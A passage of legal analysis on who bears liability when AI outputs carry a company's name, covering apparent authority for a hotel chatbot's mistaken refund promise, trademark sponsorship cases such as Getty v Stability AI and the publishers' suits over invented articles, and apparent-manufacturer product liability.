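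Hospitals have had less success with such notices. In *Terence Williams v. Dimensions Health Corporation* (2022), an ambulance crew took Williams, a badly injured driver, to a hospital because the state had designated it as a trauma centre. The on-call surgeon treated him negligently, and he lost both legs. The hospital argued that the surgeon was an independent contractor, but a jury found that he was the hospital's agent, and the court entered judgment for about 6.1 million dollars. The trial judge then set aside the verdict against the hospital, and the Maryland Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed that decision.

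The court followed its 1977 ruling in *Mehlman v. Powell*, where the setting had amounted to a representation that the emergency room doctors worked for the hospital. The emergency room was part of the hospital, no sign indicated that its doctors worked for anyone else, and people go to a hospital only for medical care. In Williams's case, the hospital relied on a consent form with about 25 dense paragraphs in small print. Williams had not signed it, and the judges doubted that a lay reader would have understood it as a disclaimer of responsibility. They held that notice must be meaningful and must come while the patient can still choose.

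A person booking a hotel room has far more chance to choose than a patient in an ambulance. The Maryland court contrasted emergencies with *Peter v. Vullo* (2014), a North Carolina case about scheduled surgery, in which large print above the patient's signature line was sufficient notice. A chain that clearly displays the local owner's name on the booking page therefore has a much better defence than the hospital had.

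### Proof that the customer relied on the name

In February 1981, Sarah and James Crinkley found the Holiday Inn near the Charlotte Civic Center full, so they chose the Holiday Inn in Concord from the chain's directory. Robbers forced their way into the room, beat James and tied up both guests. The motel's assistant manager had known that a gang was attacking guests in the area, but a supervisor had decided against extra security. In *Crinkley v. Holiday Inns, Inc.* (1988), the Fourth Circuit upheld a verdict totaling $500,000, with Holiday Inns liable on the basis of apparent agency. James had testified that he could not distinguish franchised inns from those the chain owned.

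In the Fourth Circuit's *Case v. Holiday Inns, Inc.* (1988), an intruder knocked Sandra Case, a company pilot, unconscious and robbed her at a Holiday Inn in Asheville. Her employer had made the reservation, and there was no evidence that she would have refused to stay if she had known that a franchisee ran the hotel. She had turned down a chance to spend the night elsewhere, but the court wrote that "[i]nertia is not reliance" and thought her refusal showed only an unwillingness to change plans.

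Courts differ over how precise the customer's belief has to be. The Oregon Court of Appeals found it enough that the customer expected the same quality at every McDonald's and relied on the company's reputation. McDonald's had argued that she also had to connect her good experiences at other restaurants with ownership by McDonald's Corporation. The court called this argument "at best, disingenuous", because the company's own insistence on uniformity made it hard for her to know who owned them. In Maryland, the majority accepted that Williams and the ambulance crew had looked to the hospital for treatment, but two dissenting judges wanted evidence that Williams himself believed the surgeon worked for the hospital.

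### The argument that a branded chatbot has apparent authority

The franchise and hospital cases all concern people or businesses that appeared to belong to a larger organisation. Anastasia Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that the same doctrine covers customer service chatbots. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A business presents a chatbot to its customers, under its own name, as an official service channel.
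2. Customers reasonably infer that the chatbot has authority to tell them the business's terms.
3. Their belief comes from what the business did, and not only from what the chatbot produced.
4. If a customer acts on the answer, the business has to honour it.

She adds that the business can test, limit and monitor the chatbot, while customers cannot tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one when they rely on it. She answers the objection that liability would discourage companies from experimenting by arguing that it would push them towards greater accuracy, clearer limits and real human review. These are good reasons to hold the deployer liable, but they do not by themselves show that apparent authority is the right legal basis, and her main example, the Air Canada chatbot ruling, rested on negligent misrepresentation.

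The most basic objection is that software cannot be an agent. Kleinberger's textbook on agency (2011) and McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) both accept this. If they are right, the first step fails, because there is nobody to whom the business could appear to have given authority.

Hinojosa responds that existing doctrine applies without treating AI as a legal person. The Restatement's phrase "agent or other actor" gives her some support, and the Maryland Court of Appeals read it to mean that non-agents can have apparent authority. But the non-agent in that case was a surgeon, and the phrase more naturally covers a person who is not an agent than a program, which could never be one.

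The doctrine of apparent authority exists to protect an outsider's reasonable belief. The law firm Thomson Geer notes that people dealing with an AI agent may reasonably assume it is a person with authority. A guest using a hotel's chat window, for example, may not know whether a program or a receptionist is answering. It would be strange if the guest's right to rely on a promise depended on something only the hotel knew.

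This reply works better for promises than for injuries. Apparent agency in an injury case is a form of vicarious liability, so it has the same problem as respondeat superior, which is that a chatbot commits no wrong. The Florida Supreme Court noted that where the apparent agent is not liable, "there is nothing to impute". Apparent authority to make a contract avoids this problem because the question is only whether the company has to keep a promise. The Harbour assistant's refund promise therefore fits the doctrine better than a wrong answer about whether the hotel has a lift.

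A company can also attack the second step by arguing that putting its brand on a channel does not endorse every statement made there. This is Judge Seitz's point about the used van, and it is partly right, because apparent authority is always limited to certain kinds of act. If the Harbour assistant offered to sell a guest the hotel minibus, the logo above the chat window would not make the offer believable. Cancellation terms are different, because guests expect a hotel's assistant to answer questions about them. The hotel also cannot rely on the fact that nobody approved the particular sentence, because nobody approved the receptionist's late check-out either.

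Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, suggests treating an AI system's programming and instructions as its actual authority. On that approach, a hotel that had told its assistant never to promise refunds could say that the promise was unauthorised. The hotel would still have the problem that the guest could not see the instruction.

The third objection is narrower and harder to answer. The hotel may accept that its assistant could state the cancellation terms but deny that it ever held the assistant out as able to change them. Principals can publicly limit what their representatives may do. In the English case *Overbrooke Estates Ltd v Glencombe Properties Ltd*, summarised by isurv, a seller's auction catalogue stated that the auctioneers had no authority to make representations about the property. A buyer complained that the auctioneers had misinformed him by telephone before the sale, but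 the court held that the notice had effectively limited their authority.

The traveller, however, asked only what would happen if the trip had to be cancelled. To trust the answer, the traveller had to believe that the assistant could report the hotel's rules, not that it could change them. The objection would be stronger against customers who bargain with a chatbot until it gives them a discount. It may still affect the kind of claim the traveller can bring. If the assistant had authority only to report the terms, a wrong report may not alter the contract, and the traveller might have to sue over a careless false statement instead.

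Some of these difficulties disappear if the chatbot's answer is itself the company's manifestation. McDermott accepts that a chatbot can be an "instrumentality" of a business even though it cannot be an agent, and Hinojosa writes that businesses "speak through the tools they deploy". On this view, a refund confirmation in the chat window comes from the hotel just as the text on its refunds page does. The rule that agents cannot create their own authority then does not apply, because the hotel and the chatbot are not two parties.

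Apparent authority is therefore unnecessary against the deployer. A hotel can't claim that its own letter lacked authority, though it can argue that a sensible reader would have noticed the mistake. It also can't argue both that its chatbot is not an agent and that the chatbot exceeded an agent's powers.

This view also has a weakness. Somebody at the hotel chooses the words of a letter, but the hotel's managers chose only to switch the assistant on. Under Diplock's conditions, their representation would be the decision to deploy it, and a court would still have to decide which answers that decision covered. The alternative would be to attribute every output to the company, as the electronic contracting statutes do for automated acts that form contracts. *Agentic AI Part II*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, predicts that courts will ask whether the deployer authorised the conduct, using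 the familiar categories of authority. Lawyers may therefore keep using the vocabulary of agency for software that they do not regard as an agent.

### What the traveller can claim from the Harbour chain

The dispute over whether software can be an agent matters less for the chain's liability than for the hotel's. The traveller can argue that the hotel, which is a legal person, is the chain's apparent agent, and that the assistant's promise counts as the hotel's own. The chain would then be in much the same position as McDonald's or Holiday Inns.

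Apparent authority requires a manifestation by the chain, so the assistant's name is not enough by itself. If the hotel or its vendor named the assistant "Harbour" without asking the chain, only the hotel has claimed a connection, and an alleged agent's claims do not bind the principal. If the chain's brand manual required the name, or the chain supplied the same chat window to every hotel, the chain made the manifestation. If the chain knew about the assistant and left it running, the traveller could rely on estoppel or on the chain's acquiescence, as the architects did with Kapoor's board.

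| What the evidence shows | Effect on the claim against the chain |
|---|---|
| The chain requires the same website and assistant at every hotel | Helps, because the chain created the uniform appearance |
| The chain's advertising invites guests to trust any Harbour hotel | Helps, if the traveller saw it |
| The site carries the Harbour name and colours and little else from the chain | Probably fatal in Florida; possibly enough for a jury in Oregon |
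| The local owner's name appears clearly beside the booking button | Hurts, because the traveller could still have gone elsewhere |
| The local owner's name appears only deep in the website's terms | Hurts less, because few guests would see it in time |
| The traveller's employer chose the hotel | Hurts, unless the employer's reliance counts |

To claim against the chain, the traveller must prove that they trusted the Harbour name as well as the refund promise, for example by showing that they chose the hotel because other Harbour hotels had been reliable. Trusting the promise is enough for a claim against the hotel, so a traveller who picked it as the cheapest result on a comparison site may have a good claim against the hotel and none against the chain.

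The chain's liability also depends on the type of claim. If the traveller sues for carelessness, the chain is liable only for a wrong that the hotel committed, and there may be none if the model invented the policy. A contract claim avoids this problem, but the traveller must show that the hotel appeared to be selling the room on the chain's behalf. Such a claim goes further than those in the franchise cases, in which customers relied on a brand for safety and quality and sued over physical injuries.

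The contract claim could depend on the paperwork. Gizzi's receipt for the van was a Texaco credit invoice, and Williams received many bills from the hospital but none from the surgeon. If the chain's booking system took the 600 dollars and sent a confirmation under the Harbour name alone, the traveller could reasonably believe that the chain was the seller. That belief would be less reasonable if the confirmation named the local company, or if the traveller, before paying, saw booking terms like Marriott's, which make each property responsible for the reservation.

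The chain can be liable even after the franchise ends. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which continues for as long as outsiders can reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority. If the chain expelled the hotel but left it in the Harbour directory for another month, a guest who booked through the directory could still have a claim.

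The vendor faces no claim of this kind, because its name appears nowhere and the traveller cannot have relied on it. The developer's name does appear, in the "Powered by" line and the watermark, but a reasonable guest would not conclude from either that an AI company sets a hotel's cancellation terms. In *Bradford v. Jai Medical Systems* (2014), Maryland's highest court similarly held that a patient could not hold a health insurer responsible for a podiatrist merely because he belonged to its network. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025), Christina Lee argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with the hidden influence of the companies behind AI agents, and proposes adapting it. Apparent authority cannot reach that influence because the doctrine depends on what the customer sees.

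The Harbour chain could reduce its risk by giving its hotels more freedom over how they look and what they call their assistants. But a franchisor may need to impose some uniformity to keep its trademark protection, as the Oregon judges acknowledged. The chain could more easily keep the common design and put the local owner's name at the top of the chat window, where guests will read it before they book.

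## Trademark law: the appearance of sponsorship or approval

A franchisor such as the Harbour chain makes its hotels look alike partly to protect its trademark, the name or symbol by which customers recognise its business. Judges in trademark cases have argued for decades about what people infer from a mark, including whether they take it as a sign of approval. Their answers are useful for AI outputs that carry a company's name, but nearly all of them come from disputes between businesses over who may use a mark, and the customer who trusted it is rarely a party.

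### Confusion about more than origin

The main US trademark statute is the Lanham Act of 1946. Section 43(a) makes a business liable if it uses a name or symbol in a way likely to confuse people about its "affiliation, connection, or association" with somebody else, or about the "origin, sponsorship, or approval" of its goods, services or commercial activities. The owner of the mark does not have to prove that anyone was actually confused.

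That list covers most of what a reader might infer from a name on an AI output: whose channel it is, whose tool made it and who approves of it. It does not cover who will take responsibility for the output if it is wrong.

The original Act was narrower. For registered marks, it required confusion among purchasers about the source of the goods, until Congress deleted the words about purchasers and source in 1962. Congress added the words about affiliation, sponsorship and approval to section 43(a) in 1988. By then courts were already arguing about sponsorship, mostly in cases about clothing and jewellery.

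In *Boston Professional Hockey Association v. Dallas Cap & Emblem* (1975), a company had made and sold embroidered copies of National Hockey League teams' badges without a licence. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and nearby states, ruled for the teams. It held that buyers only had to know the badges were the teams' trademarks, regardless of who they thought had made the copies. The judges conceded that this might tilt trademark law slightly away from protecting the public and towards protecting the teams' business.

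The Ninth Circuit refused to follow the Fifth Circuit in *International Order of Job's Daughters v. Lindeburg* (1980). Job's Daughters, a society for young women, had sued a jeweller who sold rings and pins with its emblem. The court observed that people wear emblems to show what they belong to, and that it would be naive to assume they also believe the organisation made or sponsored the jewellery. Job's Daughters had not identified any customer who was misled. The Fifth Circuit had itself retreated a little in 1977, when it insisted in a case about Kentucky Fried Chicken packaging that an owner must still prove likely confusion.

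Proof became easier again in *Boston Athletic Association v. Sullivan* (1989), where the organiser of the Boston Marathon sued over unlicensed T-shirts that referred to the race. The First Circuit presumed confusion because the seller had deliberately referred to the marathon and people bought the shirts for that reason, though the seller could try to rebut the presumption. Two years later the same court refused to stop a television station from using "Boston Marathon" for its coverage, because it saw no good evidence that viewers would think the station had an official licence.

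The Fifth Circuit took up the argument again in *LSU v. Smack Apparel* (2008). Smack sold T-shirts in the colours of four universities, with jokes about their football teams, and the court held that fans would probably think the universities had sponsored or approved them. Smack objected that fans did not care about official sponsorship, but the court treated that as a separate matter from what fans believed.

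In *Irrelevant Confusion* (2010), Mark Lemley and Mark McKenna argue that trademark law should focus on mistakes about who makes a product or who is responsible for its quality. They would require an owner complaining of any other mistake, such as a false belief in sponsorship, to prove that it affected people's decisions to buy. For example, a fan who wrongly believes that a university licensed a T-shirt usually still gets the T-shirt they wanted.

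I find this persuasive for T-shirts,

 which buyers can inspect for themselves, and much less so for information. Somebody reading a news summary or a refund policy often has nothing except the name by which to judge whether it is true. A false belief about approval is then also a belief about quality, the kind of mistake that Lemley and McKenna would keep within the law.

### The owner's remedy and the customer's loss

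In all these cases the owner of the mark sued to stop someone else from using it. An owner who wins can get an injunction (a court order to stop) and sometimes the infringer's profits or damages for its own losses, but customers get nothing, even if the mark misled them.

The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that consumers cannot sue under the Lanham Act. A consumer "hoodwinked into purchasing a disappointing product" may have suffered a real injury, but the Act protects commercial interests in reputation and sales. *Lexmark* concerned the false-advertising half of section 43(a), but its reasoning applies equally to the trademark half. In the United Kingdom, too, the infringement claim belongs to the owner of the mark. Customers have to rely on other law, such as consumer protection statutes, normally against the business that misused the mark, which has usually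 harmed the owner as well.

Trademark cases may still help a customer indirectly, as evidence. Apparent authority requires a reasonable belief, and courts have disagreed about what a logo leads reasonable people to believe. Trademark lawyers have long measured what people believe when they see a logo, but the belief they measure differs from the one apparent authority requires.

| | Trademark infringement | Apparent authority |
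|---|---|---|
| Whose belief counts | A sizeable share of the relevant public | The customer who is suing, if reasonable |
| What they must believe | That there is some link, which may be only approval | That one business may act for another |
| What caused the belief | The defendant's use of the mark | The brand owner's own words or conduct |
| Reliance on the belief | Unnecessary | Necessary |

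In a survey from *Anheuser-Busch v. Balducci* (1994), 58% of respondents thought a humour magazine needed permission to use the Michelob name in a mock advertisement for "Michelob Oily" beer, but only 6% thought the advertisement was real. The first figure is therefore weak evidence of who people thought was speaking. In *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), Justice Sotomayor similarly warned that survey answers about parodies may merely reflect a mistaken belief that every parody needs the owner's permission.

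Courts may also treat the same survey percentage differently in trademark and apparent authority cases. When the National Football League sued Delaware over a state lottery based on its games, surveys found that about a fifth of people thought the League had authorised the lottery. In 1977 the judge ordered Delaware to print a disclaimer. If a fifth of hotel guests thought a franchisor would honour a refund, a court deciding apparent authority might conclude that the belief was unusual.

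The third row of the table is the most difficult for customers. An infringer by definition uses the mark without the owner's consent, so the customer's claim against the owner gets weaker as the owner's infringement claim gets stronger. However, if the owner knew about the misuse and let it continue, the customer could have a claim based on estoppel.

Surveys are more promising where the owner has licensed the mark. Suppose the traveller's lawyers showed one group of people the Harbour booking page as it was, and another group the same page with the local company's name beside the chat window. They could ask both groups who sets the refund terms and who would have to pay. Asking whether Harbour had approved the website would be pointless, because it had. A large difference in their answers would be good evidence that the page itself created the belief, and better evidence than the Florida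 and Oregon courts had when they disagreed about franchise logos.

A franchisor does not contradict itself if it tells one court that the public treats its logo as a guarantee and another that everybody knows the local owner is independent. Guests could reasonably believe that Harbour sets standards for its hotels without believing that it pays their debts.

### The licensor's duty to control quality

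A trademark owner that lets others use its mark must supervise the quality of what they sell. The classic explanation is in *Dawn Donut v. Hart's Food Stores* (1959), in which a chain of grocery shops in Rochester, New York, argued that Dawn Donut, a maker of doughnut mix, had lost its rights by failing to supervise the bakeries that used its name. The Second Circuit explained that the public is badly placed to discover misleading uses of a mark, so the licensor has to take reasonable steps to detect and prevent them. Dawn Donut kept its registration, though one judge wanted a closer look at how much it had supervised the bakeries.

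In *Barcamerica v. Tyfield Importers* (2002), the Ninth Circuit held that Barcamerica had forfeited the mark "Leonardo Da Vinci" through "naked licensing", meaning licensing without adequate control. Barcamerica had licensed the name to a Californian winery without any contractual right to control quality. Its principal, George Barca, occasionally tasted the wine and otherwise relied on the reputation of a winemaker who had since died. The court considered the wine's actual quality irrelevant.

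This duty appears to help injured customers. If the law requires the Harbour chain to control its hotels, a customer could argue that the chain has the control needed for vicarious liability, or that it was careless in failing to use that control.

The Seventh Circuit rejected the first argument in *Oberlin v. Marlin American* (1979), holding that the purpose of the Lanham Act was to protect the integrity of trademarks, "not to create a federal law of agency". The licensor's duty to supervise is limited to that purpose. It gives the licensor no control over the licensee's daily operations beyond what uniform quality requires, and does not "automatically" make the licensor a principal under state law.

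In *Mini Maid v. Maid Brigade* (1992), a franchisee of the cleaning company Maid Brigade had infringed the trademark of a competitor, Mini Maid, which argued that the franchisor should have used reasonable diligence to prevent it. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed. The franchisor would be liable if it had intentionally induced the infringement or knowingly taken part in it, but its duty to supervise the use of its own mark did not require it to police all of the franchisee's conduct toward others.

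Under these decisions, licensors can exercise enough control to avoid losing the mark without becoming liable for every licensee's mistakes. The Wisconsin court in the Arby's case took the same view of brand standards. But the word "automatically" in *Oberlin* suggests that a licensor may still be liable if it controls more than the trademark requires, as McDonald's may have done with its food-handling manuals. Licensors of defective goods may also be liable under separate product liability rules.

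The duty gives customers no claim of their own either. In *Dawn Donut* and *Barcamerica*, a business accused of infringement complained of poor supervision, and the trademark owner risked losing the mark. If a guest proved that the Harbour chain never checked its hotels' assistants, that could help competitors challenge Harbour's mark, but the guest would still need a duty of care or an agency relationship to recover the 600 dollars.

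### Watermarks that nobody meant to apply

An AI model can also put a company's mark on an output unintentionally and without the company's permission. Getty Images licenses photographs and illustrations, some of them under the iStock name, and overlays its previews with a watermark. Stability AI trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on data that included some of these previews. The model learned to associate certain kinds of picture with the grey watermark banner, and sometimes added the banner to new images.

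In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Smith (2025) had to decide whether Stability or the person typing the prompt had used Getty's marks. Earlier European rulings protected companies that only provide the technical conditions for someone else to use a mark, such as Google when it sold trademarks as advertising keywords or Amazon when it stored a seller's perfume. Using a mark requires active behaviour and direct or indirect control.

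Stability's barrister argued that the user controlled the model, but accepted under questioning that "complete control" was an overstatement. Professor Farid, an expert witness, contrasted the model with Photoshop, where the user places every pixel. With an image generator, the user writes a prompt, presses a button and loses control of the output. Both sides agreed that nobody wants a watermark on their picture, so it was hard to see how users could be controlling whether one appeared. Stability had trained the later models itself, could have filtered the training images, and offered the models to the public. The judge held that the watermark was Stability's commercial communication, even if Stability's terms made users wholly responsible for their images.

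Stability was responsible for "Getty Images" appearing on pictures even though nobody at the company chose to put it there. This finding is important for AI outputs generally, but it concerns the use of a mark and does not decide who is responsible for other content in an image or a chatbot's answer.

The judge then considered what users would think the watermark meant, dividing them into people who downloaded the model, people who used Stability's developer platform, and people who used DreamStudio, its simpler website. The first two groups would generally understand that the watermark came from the training data, but a significant proportion of them might infer that Getty had licensed its pictures for training. Some DreamStudio users might believe that Getty had supplied the image itself.

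There was little evidence of actual confusion. Reddit users discussed the watermarks, but most knew that they came from training. One customer wrote to Getty in October 2022 that over half of the images from a particular prompt had an iStock watermark. He asked whether he could legally use them and how Stable Diffusion licensed material from Getty. When Getty replied that there was no affiliation, he answered that he had "kind of assumed as much". The judge still treated him as confused, because he had felt the need to ask.

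Stability argued that Getty would have received many such queries if confusion were common. The judge, Smith, thought most users would throw the picture away and generate another. That is a sensible explanation for the lack of queries, but it also suggests that the confusion did little harm, which is Lemley and McKenna's complaint about sponsorship cases. When Getty argued that Stability was profiting from Getty's reputation, Smith herself relied on the fact that users would not want the watermarked images.

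The judge's findings of infringement covered only iStock watermarks from the first versions of the model, when people used those versions through Stability's own services, and Getty Images watermarks from version 2.1. They rested on a handful of example pictures, one of which had a watermark that seemed to read "imaiges". She could not tell how many similar pictures British users had generated. Getty's claim for damage to its reputation failed, partly because its only examples of its watermark on pornographic images came from its own experiments.

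Both Getty and Stability presented the judgment as a victory, as Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) notes. In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on a copyright point but refused to let Stability appeal on trademarks, according to Popple and Acton (2026). Getty's case in the Court of Appeal is therefore about copyright, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* explains. The trademark findings may have limited practical effect, since newer versions of Stable Diffusion screen images to reduce watermarks, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. The firm also reports that Getty has refiled its American case in California.

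In June 2026 Getty announced an agreement for OpenAI to display its pictures (Gould, 2026, *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*). Somebody who now sees Getty's name in an AI product has more reason to assume the developer has a licence than the customer who wrote in 2022. But a deal with one developer is not a representation about another. If a newspaper printed a synthetic "news photo" because it trusted a watermark that Stable Diffusion had drawn, it would have no claim against Getty under apparent authority, since Getty had done nothing to connect itself with the picture.

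### Articles that the publisher never wrote

Text models can put a publisher's name on an invented article. Fourteen publishers, including Forbes, the Guardian and Vox Media, have sued the Canadian AI company Cohere over its Command models. They allege that when a user asks Command for a particular article with search turned off, it often makes up the text and presents it under the publisher's name.

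In November 2025, Judge McMahon denied Cohere's motion to dismiss the trademark claims (*Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Cohere first argued that it had not used the marks in commerce, because customers pay for access to the system and not for individual answers. The judge found it sufficient at this stage that the marks appeared in a free trial designed to attract paying customers. The publishers also alleged that the fake articles drew readers and subscriptions away from them.

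Cohere also objected that the publishers had not identified anyone who was actually confused. They did not need to, because the marks in Command's output were indistinguishable from the originals. The judge added that confusion was especially plausible because publishers had announced licences with other AI companies.

Cohere's third argument was that Command used the names only to identify the articles users had requested. US law allows a business to refer to another company's product by its name, under a defence called nominative fair use. The publishers replied that, on Cohere's logic, anybody could use "Chanel" to identify handbags that Chanel had not made. The judge agreed and doubted that the defence applied, though she left a final decision for later. She described the claim as a classic case of passing off, in which a business presents its own goods as somebody else's.

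The judge was ruling on the complaint and had to assume that the allegations were true, so the publishers still have to prove them. But their claim avoids the main weakness of the T-shirt cases, because the publisher's name is the reason to believe the article, and a reader who trusts an invented report may act on it.

*Dow Jones v. Perplexity* is at a similarly early stage. The publishers of the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post* allege, among other things, that the AI search company Perplexity attributes false information to them. In August 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case or move it to California, but that decision concerned jurisdiction and venue and did not test the false attribution claim (Bloomberg Law, *Case*, 2025). In April 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to hand over seven more months of user logs (Moreno, *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity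 AI Logs*, 2026). Those logs could help show how often real users saw false attributions, which was the evidence missing in Getty's case.

The *New York Times* has made similar claims against Perplexity. According to Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat*, Perplexity responds that citing a source does not suggest an affiliation with it. This is a good defence of an accurate citation, since few readers of a footnote think the cited author approved the text above it. The defence is weaker when the cited article does not contain the statement, because readers are then misled about what the newspaper reported, whatever they believe about affiliation.

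CNN (2026) makes the more direct allegation that Perplexity's products generated invented text claiming an affiliation with CNN and mentioning a paid upgrade. Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II* reports that Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster have brought a similar trademark claim against OpenAI over errors displayed beside their names. Even if a user paid because of the invented affiliation, apparent authority would not make CNN liable, because nobody can become a company's agent merely by saying they are one.

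In December 2024, Apple's software, which condensed several phone notifications into one, produced a summary shown as coming from the BBC News app. It falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple, saying that its audiences must be able to trust journalism "published in our name". In January 2025 another summary announced the winner of the world darts championship before the final. Apple promised clearer labels, then suspended the summaries for news apps. It brought them back later that year with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning.

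Here the BBC itself had sent the notifications and the icon was genuine, but Apple had rewritten the words beneath it. It was entirely reasonable for a reader to believe that the BBC had reported the story. Yet the BBC had neither written the false sentence nor presented Apple as its editor, and its public complaint would have made it difficult to argue that it had carelessly let the impression stand. The episode shows why a reasonable mistake about the source of a statement is not enough for liability unless the brand owner also did something to cause it.

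### The Harbour name on the assistant

The traveller has no trademark claim against anyone. In the ordinary version of the example, there may not even be confusion about sponsorship. The traveller was mistaken about the refund, but a guest who believes that Harbour approved the hotel is right, because the chain licensed its name to the hotel.

The position changes if the franchise agreement covers the sign and the website but not a chatbot, and the hotel names its assistant "Harbour" anyway. The chain could then sue the hotel for infringement or breach of contract, and perhaps force it to rename the assistant, but this would not refund the traveller. These steps would help the chain argue that it had never held the assistant out as its own, provided that it objected when it found out. The argument would be much less convincing if the chain had known about the name for months and complained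 only after the traveller did.

The chain also has to decide how closely to supervise assistants that carry its name. Neglecting them entirely would be unwise, though a court would look at its control over the hotels as a whole before finding that it had forfeited the mark. The chain could require every assistant to answer from the hotel's current terms and test a sample of answers each month. That looks like the quality control a licensor can exercise under *Oberlin* without becoming a principal. If the chain wrote the refund answers itself, or decided which guests received refunds, the traveller could argue that it controlled the part of the business that caused the loss.

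Now suppose the traveller had asked a general AI search engine instead of the hotel's assistant, and it had invented a refund policy and attributed it to Harbour. The chain would be in the publishers' position and might have a claim against the search company for misusing its name. Neither the chain nor the hotel would have made the promise or given the search engine apparent authority to make it, so the traveller would have to seek a remedy from the search company, on the ground that the false answer was its own.

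## Putting one's name on a product

Trademark law gives a misled customer no claim, but product liability law sometimes does. A company that puts its name on goods another firm made may be liable for the injuries they cause, as if it had made them. Lawyers call such a company an apparent manufacturer. No other doctrine gives a name so much weight. But judges developed it for tinned food and tools, and it deals with physical injuries far better than with harm from bad advice.

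### From house labels to section 400

The rule began with American shops and wholesalers that sold other firms' goods under their own labels. In the early twentieth century a seller owed buyers much less than a manufacturer did, but judges held a seller to the manufacturer's duty if it had led the public to believe it was the maker. The Illinois Supreme Court collected the old cases in *Hebel v. Sherman Equipment* (1982). In one of them, a 1932 Connecticut case, a jagged piece of tin in a can of corned beef fatally injured a customer. An Argentine company had packed the meat, but the label carried only the trademark of the distributor, Armour, and the court held that Armour had put the beef out as its own.

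Under a rule in the American Law Institute's first Restatement of Torts (1934), kept as section 400 of the second (1965), anyone who "puts out as his own product a chattel manufactured by another" has the manufacturer's liability. A chattel is a movable thing. Under the drafters' comment d, a company does this if it appears to be the maker, so that buyers trust its care in making the product, or if the product appears to have been made specially for the company, so that buyers trust it to have insisted on good work. A trade name or trademark on the product can create either impression.

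Small print rarely protects the company from liability. Putting "made for" before its name is not enough, because a casual reader notices the name and overlooks the qualification. The label has to make clear who the real maker is and that the company only sells or distributes the goods.

Judges have justified the rule in two ways, and the choice between them affects whether a company can avoid liability by naming the real maker on the label. The usual justification is estoppel, which stops a company that won customers by looking like the maker from denying it afterwards. Some judges have instead stressed that the label hid the real maker and left the injured customer with nobody else to sue, a problem that printing the maker's name solves. Under estoppel, naming the maker on the back of the box may not be enough, because a customer who was drawn by the big name on the front has still relied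 on it.

Section 400 lost much of its purpose once American courts began holding commercial sellers strictly liable for defective products, regardless of whose name was on the label. The Illinois court thought the newer rule had in effect absorbed Section 400. Current disputes concern companies that neither made nor sold the product but let their name appear on it, chiefly parent companies and licensors. The Harbour chain is in that position with the hotel's assistant.

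### Whose belief counts

The Washington Supreme Court's *Rublee v. Carrier Corporation* (2018) isolates the effect of a name unusually well. Vernon Rublee, a machinist at a naval shipyard from 1966 to 1980, worked with insulating cement that contained asbestos, and he died of mesothelioma in 2015. Quigley made the cement. The drug company Pfizer bought Quigley in 1968, and Pfizer's name then appeared on the bags, invoices and advertising. Quigley later went bankrupt, and a federal injunction protected Pfizer from asbestos claims based on its ownership or control of Quigley. The injunction did not bar claims based on section 400, so Rublee's widow had to base her case on the use of Pfizer's name.

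The Washington judges considered three tests that courts use to identify an apparent manufacturer:

- **Actual reliance:** the buyer or user really did rely, and reasonably, on the company's trademark, reputation or assurances of quality.
- **Objective reliance:** an ordinary, reasonable consumer could infer from the company's labels, advertising and other materials that it made the product.
- **Enterprise liability:** the company took part in the business of making and marketing the product and profited from it.

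All the judges chose objective reliance, which most courts prefer, but they disagreed about whose view to take. The majority took the view of an ordinary consumer of the product, looking at everything Pfizer had put its name to, including invoices that only the shipyard's buyers saw. It asked whether that consumer could infer that Pfizer made the cement and rely on Pfizer's reputation as an assurance of quality. The majority thought this a close question. Some advertisements showed the two logos side by side above the words "Manufacturers of Refractories", the trade term for heat-resistant materials, while the bags apparently named Quigley as the manufacturer and Pfizer as its parent. The court did not find Pfizer liable but sent the case back for a jury to decide.

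Justice Yu, dissenting, would have judged the question from the perspective of the shipyard's purchasing staff, who decided what to buy and received documents that consistently described the cement as Quigley's. She added that nobody can rely on an invoice they have never seen. Her argument is stronger if the doctrine rests on reliance, since a machinist does not choose the navy's cement. The majority's result is easier to justify on another ground its opinion also mentions, that a company that gains by having its name on a product should share the cost of the injuries.

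In *Hebel*, the Illinois court had preferred the buyer's view. A 16-year-old worker at a petrol station's car wash caught his foot in the conveyor. Nearly every machine there prominently displayed the logo of the manufacturer Sherman, but another firm, Haverberg, had made the conveyor and left it unlabelled. The court considered it irrelevant that an onlooker might well have thought Sherman had supplied the whole system, because the station had bought the machines as separate items and its contract listed a Haverberg conveyor. Haverberg had also printed "Sherman" on a flyer for the conveyor, but there was no evidence that Sherman had agreed, and the court found no case in which one firm's advertising had made another an apparent manufacturer.

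Whoever chooses an AI assistant is usually not the person who relies on it. Under the Illinois approach, a court would consider the perspective of the Harbour hotel, which knows that a vendor built its assistant and so is very unlikely to mistake the chain for the maker. Under the Washington approach, it would consider the perspective of an ordinary guest, who sees the Harbour name above the chat window and no mention of a vendor. The Washington approach suits a public chatbot better because the name is there for guests to see.

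Neither approach applies everywhere. Most states that have considered section 400 have accepted it, but Michigan's highest court rejected it, and in 2009 a federal judge concluded that Illinois's product liability statute had displaced it. Since 1981, Washington's product liability statute has counted a company as a manufacturer if it "holds itself out as a manufacturer".

### Licensors that help to make the product

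The American Law Institute rewrote the rule in 1998 as section 14 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. It now covers businesses that sell or distribute another firm's product as their own. Under comment c, a seller with its own logo on the goods is liable even if it discloses who made them. Under comment d, a trademark licensor generally is not liable, even if buyers might assume it made the product, because it does not sell the product. The exception is a licensor that participates "substantially in the design, manufacture, or distribution" of the product.

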